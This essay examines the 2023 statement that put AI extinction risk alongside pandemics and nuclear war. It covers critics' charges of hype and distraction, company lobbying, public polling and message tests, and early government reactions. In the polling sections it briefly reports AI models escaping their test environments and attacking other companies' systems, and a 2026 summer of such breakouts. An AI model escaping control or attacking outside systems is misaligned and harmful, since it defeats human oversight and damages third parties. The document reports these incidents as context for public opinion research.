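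The two analogies also suggest different remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan reject nuclear-style controls because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and a cheaper way to train models could make them useless. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. To stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon, for example, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information. This approach is close to how public health agencies prepare for disease. Resilience works well against dangers that society can survive, but it offers much less protection against an AI that people can no longer control, because they may never get a chance to recover.

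### The reading that survives

None of these objections refutes the shared-list reading, which requires only that the risk be real and that extra effort could reduce it. Even the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1 percent, would have spent more of an extra $10,000 on AI than on any other danger. Vermeer doubts that AI could kill everyone but still supports safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative but want governments to prepare for misuse.

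AI risk is only partly the same kind of risk as pandemics and nuclear war. AI closely resembles an engineered pathogen in how easily it could spread and how few people it might take to misuse it. It is less like a nuclear arsenal, except in the scale of the possible harm and the rivalry between states, and even less like a natural pandemic.

Whether the three risks are equally important depends on what people count and whose forecasts they trust. For someone who trusts the superforecasters and counts expected deaths, at least AI and nuclear war are roughly equal. Ord and many of the experts would say that treating the risks as equal understates the danger from AI, while LeCun would say that it greatly exaggerates it.

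## Did the warning serve the companies or distract from present harms?

Soon after the statement's release, critics argued that it served AI executives' own interests. Likening their products to nuclear weapons advertised how powerful those products were and invited licensing rules that could keep out competitors. Critics also argued that talk of extinction might draw attention away from harms AI was already doing. Altman's 2023 requests to Congress partly fit the charge of self-interest, but OpenAI has since lobbied for something quite different. Experiments have found little sign of distraction among ordinary readers, and nobody has run a comparable test on legislators or funders.

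Critics often charged both that the warning served the companies and that it distracted from present harms. In an interview for *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong's (2023) essay in The Atlantic, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked attention from what regulators needed to fix. But either charge could be true without the other. A professor with no stake in any company can distract people with a sincere warning, and an executive who only wants publicity may make voters suspicious of AI in general.

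### The warning as advertising

Emily Bender told Wong that the fear of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". By that logic, Wong wrote, investors would be fools not to buy into a technology as transformative as fire or nuclear fission. Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had written in March, before the statement, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, according to the newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the magazine that most of the signers "mean well", but he thought they were bluffing, like someone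 who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight.

The executives with the most AI to sell mostly played down the danger, which would be surprising if alarm helped sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Even Nature, in a June 2023 editorial hostile to the warnings, remarked that tobacco and oil executives don't tend to talk about how lethal their products are.

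Altman's own record also fits the theory poorly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His warning was starker before he had a product to sell. A critic could answer that the warning was still useful to him in 2015, because he was about to recruit researchers and donors for a laboratory whose purpose was to make AI safe. Fear of AI may therefore have helped to start OpenAI, even if it did little to sell ChatGPT.

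### Why a nuclear comparison suits an incumbent

The more serious version of the self-interest charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to restrain it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated on Twitter that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation before and then taken part when legislators wrote the laws. Whittaker called the proposals for a new AI agency "an attempt at regulatory sabotage" because she expected the companies to make it ineffective.

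An article in The Conversation suggested that incumbents might want a legal barrier to competition because they couldn't keep their methods secret. Researchers had already published almost everything involved in building ChatGPT, so competitors could copy it. The Nation argued that Altman's proposals amounted to such a barrier, since only firms rich enough to invest in safety would be allowed to develop AI.

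Nuclear rules are the obvious model for such a barrier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and it bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. If governments treated AI the same way, the companies already in the lead would presumably be the recognized holders. The comparison with pandemics is much less useful to an incumbent. Governments confine the most dangerous viruses to a few laboratories, but they fight outbreaks mainly by distributing tests and vaccines as widely as they can.

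Still, an executive who knew the history of nuclear regulation might have hesitated to make the comparison. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material under government ownership, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. A company that convinced Congress it was building something like a nuclear bomb might lose control of it. OpenAI's May 2023 proposal for an international agency also exempted models below a certain level of capability, which would have spared most startups but not a rival trying to catch up with GPT-4.

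The usual reply to the charge is that most signers were academics with no company to protect. Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the statement, answers this with the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that campaigns for regulation often join "Baptists" with "bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drinking ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen cast worried researchers as the Baptists, and company heads hoping for a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a similar case, allowing that people came to their fears in good faith while others exploited those fears.

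On this account, one would expect many sincere professors to sign, so their sincerity doesn't clear the executives of self-interest. A better reply is that the statement proposes no rule, so signing it didn't mean endorsing a licensing scheme. That defends the professors well, but it is a weaker defense of Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing two weeks earlier. Andreessen had an interest too, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups that licensing might burden. A bootlegger can also be right that drink is bad for people. Whether AI might cause extinction is a separate question from who would profit if governments believed it.

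### What the companies lobbied for later

If Andreessen is right that the company heads signed to get a protected market, we would expect them to have kept asking for licenses.

In May 2023 Altman asked senators for regulation, proposing a new agency that would license powerful models and could "take that license away". Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI law proved too strict, then said after a backlash that the company had no plans to leave. Bender told Wong that "actual, sensible regulation" seemed to threaten the business model.

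Many of the executives and professors who signed the 2023 statement disagreed in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047, the first substantial American bill that would have acted on the statement's warning. It would have required safety precautions from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have spared most startups. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

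By 2025 Altman had dropped the request for licenses. At a Senate hearing in May called "Winning the AI Race", he and three other executives urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. According to the analyst Peter Wildeford, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman now thought that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The same post includes a guess that Altman was "just doing his best to represent his business".

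The sums have grown since. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave ahead of the midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

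Much of this money has gone toward blocking regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that aim to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who push for them. OpenAI's chief strategist has promoted a state-by-state route to regulation as "reverse federalism", while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC that supports federal law overriding state law (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules*). Andreessen accused AI executives in 2023 of using fear to obtain regulation, and three years later he and Brockman were funding efforts to prevent it.

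Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) attributes the midterm spending to political divisions within the industry. One can therefore learn little from large lobbying totals without knowing what the lobbyists asked for.

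The prediction about licenses has held up poorly, at least for OpenAI. A federal law that overrode the states would relieve startups as much as incumbents, so it isn't a barrier to entry. A weaker charge of self-interest is still plausible, because a company can welcome regulation in general and fight the particular rules that would bind it. Altman's conduct over the EU law and OpenAI's opposition to the California bill both fit that charge. But even if his support for regulation was insincere, that doesn't show he was insincere about the danger. Anthropic's spending fits sincere worry about AI, but it would also fit Andreessen's theory if Anthropic could meet the rules it wants more easily than its rivals could.

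### What extinction might crowd out

Lazar and colleagues ranked present harms first because they were more urgent. Critics who call the warning a distraction go further and claim that talking about extinction makes people do less about everything else.

Nature's editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said debates about biased decisions, lost jobs and facial recognition were "being starved of oxygen". Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called talk of existential risk a diversion tactic by people who had invested heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems, such as biased data and the loss of privacy.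 Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) found a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the signers had created the technology and already had the power to make it less harmful.

Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that extinction might get more attention than present harms because the end of civilization would hurt the privileged too. Algorithms now mostly hurt marginalized people, she said, and others find that easy to ignore. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes a letter in which a group of digital-rights advocates, including Gebru, made a related complaint. They wrote that the harms fell disproportionately on their own communities, and objected to a debate dominated by white men. Because their complaint was partly about who gets to speak, it could be justified even if the public worried about bias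 as much as before.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers, describes how the distraction might work. Institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so making extinction a priority draws attention from other problems even if everyone agrees that they matter. The researchers list pandemics and nuclear war among the neglected problems, so on their view CAIS was drawing attention away from the dangers it had used for comparison.

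The philosopher Émile Torres is often counted among these critics, but Torres's essay *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) mentions distraction only in passing. It is mainly about a cluster of futurist ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that Torres and Gebru believe inspired the statement. Torres argues that people who hold these views don't mind if *Homo sapiens* disappears, provided that worthy successors, perhaps digital ones, take its place, but would consider it a catastrophe if the successors lacked something valuable, such as consciousness. This might be a reason to distrust what some signers hope for, but it doesn't give others a reason to reject the warning, since a machine that killed everyone in pursuit of a pointless goal would be a disaster by both Torres's standards and the signers'. Torres also grants that not every signer shares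 the ideology.

Hendrycks replied to the distraction charge on the day of the release, writing that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Huw Price made a similar point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to Nature, asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Brauner and Chan added in their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

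Hendrycks's "yes/and" answer is easy to apply to concern but harder to apply to money or hearings, which are limited. But a critic of the statement, writing in Undark, predicted that mitigating extinction would come down to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, "a pittance" beside the cost of dealing with lost jobs and inequality. If that is right, work on extinction can't be using much of the budget, which unintentionally supports Hendrycks's answer. The danger would be that companies and governments take credit for this cheap work and never start dealing with lost jobs and inequality.

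### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

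Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same for all three groups. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

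The table shows the change in average rating among people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with those who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that stay statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Without that correction, a study with dozens of hypotheses would find some "effects" by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
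| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

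The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They didn't make people think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable. Overall, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

In Study 2, however, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A distraction effect would look like this, since a harm such as bias may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But the drop didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one of each kind. The figures reported for Study 3 imply a range of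 about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, which may have made some difference.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction, but they describe their results for immediate harms as mixed, so the article's title is a little stronger than its findings. They also tested headlines rather than the 22-word statement, and each participant read five headlines once, which is weak evidence about people who have followed the subject for months.

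A rating scale also doesn't make participants choose between risks. They can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a congressional committee has limited time, and a morning spent on bioweapons can't also be spent on tenant screening. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and his results suggest that most readers don't treat it that way, but they can't show how a committee chair or a foundation would choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, makes the same reservation, listing agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

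### Legislators and funders

The evidence on institutions is patchier. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the distraction charge in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). For each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more investment in AI or more power for technology executives, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than any warning. Executives had influence long before they talked about extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, though readers can check its examples.

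The best examples against the claim that the warning distracted from present harms come from policymaking. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. The British AI safety summit of November 2023 gives the critics more support, because three of its four discussions of risk covered dangers related to extinction and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. They concede that trade-offs can occur, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

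Grants to groups that study present harms rose after the statement. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The increase doesn't rule out distraction, because ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, and the grants might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

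Events in 2025 provided a rough test of whether warnings about extinction distracted from present harms. At that year's AI summit in Paris, policymakers moved away from existential risk, which a commentary from Brookings welcomed because it would free them for more urgent problems. If extinction had been crowding out bias and surveillance, those subjects should have gained attention after this shift, but in Washington they didn't. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, which covered both discrimination and catastrophic risks, and the Senate hearing that May was about building AI faster than China. A change of government explains much of this, so it is weak evidence about distraction, but both sets of concerns lost ground to economic competition at the same time.

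## Did the comparison persuade the public?

Most Americans polled in the summer of 2023 agreed with the statement, but nobody has shown that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war persuaded them. Some who disagreed objected to the comparison itself. Worry about AI has grown a lot since then, though much of the growth came too late for the statement to be a likely cause.

### Polls that used the exact wording

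On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement's release, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults about it online. It estimated that 59 percent of all American adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When it asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, the estimates were 58 and 22 percent. People who take online surveys aren't typical of the country, so the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the known mix of these traits in the population to predict how all adults would answer.

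Many people who agreed with the statement were not very worried about AI. On the same estimates, 68 percent of adults worried only a little or not at all about its effects on their daily lives. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent. The median was 15 percent, and some very high answers pulled the average up to 26 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can still agree with the statement, but many of the 59 percent who agreed probably had something milder in mind than the headlines that put AI "on par" with nuclear war.

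Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about daily worry in mid-April, six weeks before the statement, and the answers had hardly changed by June. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in April, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the statement's effect, but it is a weak one because people had had only three or four days to hear the news and the question wasn't about extinction.

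The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports a higher figure. YouGov put the statement to 1,001 voters for the institute in July 2023, and 70 percent agreed, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The institute had just opened to promote policies against extreme risks from AI, so it had a reason to want a high number. More ordinary differences could also explain the 11-point gap. The poll surveyed voters rather than adults in general, and it also asked about catastrophes that AI might cause by accident, which could have raised agreement with the statement if that question came first.

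Agreement was much lower among Harvard undergraduates. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40 percent of the 273 students who had passed a reading check agreed with the statement. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree. The survey also invited students to write down their biggest concerns about AI, and of 134 answers, 44 were about lost jobs and nine about extinction. The students saw the original wording, but the abstract reports that they wanted extinction risk treated "with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war", a rewording that many newspapers had also used a year earlier. The low figure is consistent with the June 2023 poll, in which adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although a majority of them still agreed.

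Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, later surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Soares gave a talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 93 percent agreed with the statement before the talk and 96 percent agreed after it. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and one of the researchers was the speaker, so the result is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. People who had known little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

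| Survey | Date | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a talk on extinction from AI | 93% before, 96% after |

No national poll seems to have repeated the exact wording since 2023, so there is no way to tell whether agreement has risen or fallen. Kestin and Soares, who wanted a national benchmark, had to use one that was almost three years old. The four surveys also can't show how the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war affected agreement, because every respondent saw it.

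### Why people disagreed

Rethink Priorities came closer to answering this question in August 2023, when it asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers. Researchers then grouped the comments from the 342 who disagreed with the statement into themes, and a comment could count under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "it is nothing compared to wars or pandemics" |
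| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |

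Many of the comments about other priorities attacked the comparison directly. One person found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". These commenters seem to have taken "alongside" to mean that the dangers were equally important, and some might have accepted a sentence that didn't mention nuclear war.

Of the 342 people who disagreed with the statement, 36 percent cited other priorities. That is about 123 people, or 11 percent of everyone surveyed. If all of them would have agreed without the comparison, agreement would have been 11 points higher. The real loss among those who disagreed must have been smaller, because many of the 123 cited climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Someone who thought climate change would kill everyone long before AI could was objecting to the words "global priority", and would probably have rejected the twelve-word version without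 the comparison too. Among those who disagreed, 43 percent of the younger half cited other priorities, compared with 28 percent of the older half.

The comparison may also have given people an objection they would not otherwise have raised. Someone who dislikes a statement and has to explain why will look for a fault in the text, and the mention of nuclear war was easy to pick out. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know their true reasons and might have kept objecting even if someone had answered the objection they wrote down.

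The researchers also didn't formally analyze the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so there is no figure for how many, like Schneier, accepted it because it grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who rejected the comparison could still be worried about AI. One respondent who disagreed called it "something worth considering the risks of but not to that extreme". The comments are good evidence that the comparison annoyed some people, but they can't show whether it lost more support than it gained.

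### How people rank the dangers

Americans already thought AI was less dangerous than weapons of mass destruction or disease in 2018, five years before the statement. A survey that year asked them about 15 global risks, which GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* defined as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. According to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45 percent, compared with 49 percent for weapons of mass destruction and 50 percent for the spread of infectious diseases. The gap in expected impact was wider, with averages of 2.29 for AI, 2.69 for infectious diseases and 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. Only failure to address climate change scored lower than AI on impact.

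The order was much the same two years after the statement. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults that August to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55 percent, followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26), an asteroid (22) and AI (16). The statement does not rank the dangers by likelihood, so a person could agree with it without choosing AI in this poll. But if the comparison had persuaded many people that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, AI would be unlikely to rank below asteroids. In an early review of American polls, AI Impacts had also found that most people agreed with the statement but were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

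Fewer people name AI as a threat to humanity when a survey doesn't list it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to end humanity within a century. It estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or similar weapons, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that supplied a list, about 17 percent picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people find the idea plausible only once they see it, while others think of it but worry about looking silly. CAIS had published the statement partly to remove a similar worry among experts.

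### Fear without a memory

The Seismic Foundation, which wants a public movement for AI regulation, tested which messages might help to build one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. This format prevented them from rating every message highly.

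Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk came last, and it was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test versions of one message with and without a reference to nuclear war, so the test can't isolate the effect of comparing AI to nuclear war. It also measured only relative appeal, so a message about extinction might alarm people a lot and still come last if messages about their children alarm them more.

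They argued that this is because people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They considered a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped to turn Americans against nuclear weapons although nobody had lived through a nuclear war. They replied that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of the Second World War. On this account, readers can learn from the comparison how large the danger is, but it can't make them feel that danger, because they remember wars or epidemics and not anything an AI did.

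The 2025 YouGov figures count against part of this argument. Sixty-one percent of adults under 30 named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 56 percent of those over 65, though almost none of the younger group remember the Cold War. Everyone had lived through COVID-19, but only 26 percent named a pandemic. Schools, films and news reports can evidently keep people aware of a danger they don't personally remember. Lived memory may still matter more for campaigning against a danger, which is harder than naming it in a poll.

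Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that search data are a rough guide to what people care about. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no wish to belittle the idea, but their results support the campaign strategy they recommend.

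A real incident may persuade the public where a comparison can't. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women to find a convincing case for safety rules. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second version replaced these warnings with an account of an AI model that had escaped its test environment and attacked another company's systems. Participants then took catastrophic risks much more seriously, and many were horrified. The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In 2023 CAIS had no such incident to cite, so it relied on famous names and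 a comparison with other dangers.

### Concern in 2026

By 2026 the public was far more worried about AI than it had been when the statement came out. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

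This is consistent with the message test, because Americans can worry about AI, and even expect it to cause extinction, and still find lost jobs a better reason to sign a petition. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. At least three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked two other issues above AI. The statement's main request was that people treat the risk as a priority, and by this measure few voters did.

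The statement probably did not cause the new concern, given the timing. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mention AI unprompted.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
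| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The surveys of April 2023 and April 2024 were taken before and after the statement, but each had only about 300 people, so the three-point rise between them could easily be chance. The ten-point rise in 2026 is harder to dismiss as chance. The Observatory tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents in which AI systems broke out of their developers' control. The statement may have influenced opinion more slowly, for instance by making journalists more willing to report such incidents, but these figures can't show whether it did.

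Everyday worries have grown as well. In 2023, about two thirds of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten thought it would reduce the number of jobs. Lichtenberg thought anger about data centers had made people readier to believe in the risk of extinction. Anger about jobs may have had the same effect, without the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war playing any part.

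Concern has also become more partisan, at least on some questions. In the institute's poll of July 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Leaving climate change out of the statement may have helped keep it from dividing the parties in 2023, but it did not prevent a later division.

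### An experiment on the comparison alone

Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that researchers compare messages about AI alone with messages that also mention other priorities. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest model is a study led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The researchers wrote several stories about AI in two versions, one about an individual victim and one that described the same problem with statistics. They showed each of 1,794 people one story and measured their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it more. Because the two versions described the same risk, the researchers could attribute the difference to how they told the story.

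A similar test of the statement would randomly show half the participants the full sentence and the other half the twelve-word version without the comparison. The researcher would then need to ask everyone the same questions, such as how worried they are about AI, whether they support a particular law, and how they would divide a fixed budget among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. She should not rely on how many people agree with each version, because the longer sentence makes an extra claim that some people might reject even if reading it made them more worried about AI.

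If the comparison lowered agreement but raised worry or support for a law, it would still be worth using for a campaigner, despite the objections that Rethink Priorities recorded. If it lowered all three, it would have backfired. The budget question would also show whether any money for AI came out of the share for pandemics and nuclear war.

The names matter too, since most people read the sentence in a news report that listed famous signatories. The researcher could show the names to half of each group to learn whether the comparison helps only when a trusted person makes it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 59 to 64 percent, she would need about 1,500 people who saw the comparison and 1,500 who didn't, fewer in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for the largest of their experiments on distraction. With more groups, she could test pandemics and nuclear war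 separately, or add climate change to the comparison. Asking people what they took "alongside" to mean would show whether those who objected had read it as a claim of equal importance.

Such an experiment would be cheap and would help anyone writing the next public warning. But it could no longer measure the comparison's effect in May 2023, because people who have since heard about AI systems escaping their test environments have less need of a comparison with nuclear war to take the risk seriously.

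## Did governments and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons take up the grouping?

Two European leaders quoted the whole statement in 2023, and the UN secretary-general restated it as a stronger claim. But governments left the comparison out of their first international declaration on AI safety. Specialists in nuclear weapons and disease considered AI mostly as something that could worsen the dangers they already worked on, and many had started doing so before the statement came out.

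### The first days

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reposted the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that he had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with President Biden the following week. He wanted to reassure people worried by the reports, but he neither endorsed nor disputed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

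On the day of the release, a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic". According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she didn't say whether he agreed, but replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the administration was working to reduce its risks. She then called the statement a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk hadn't signed it, and she had probably confused it with the pause letter. Earlier that spring she had laughed at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth. The transcriber of the May briefing noted laughter several times, but not at this question.

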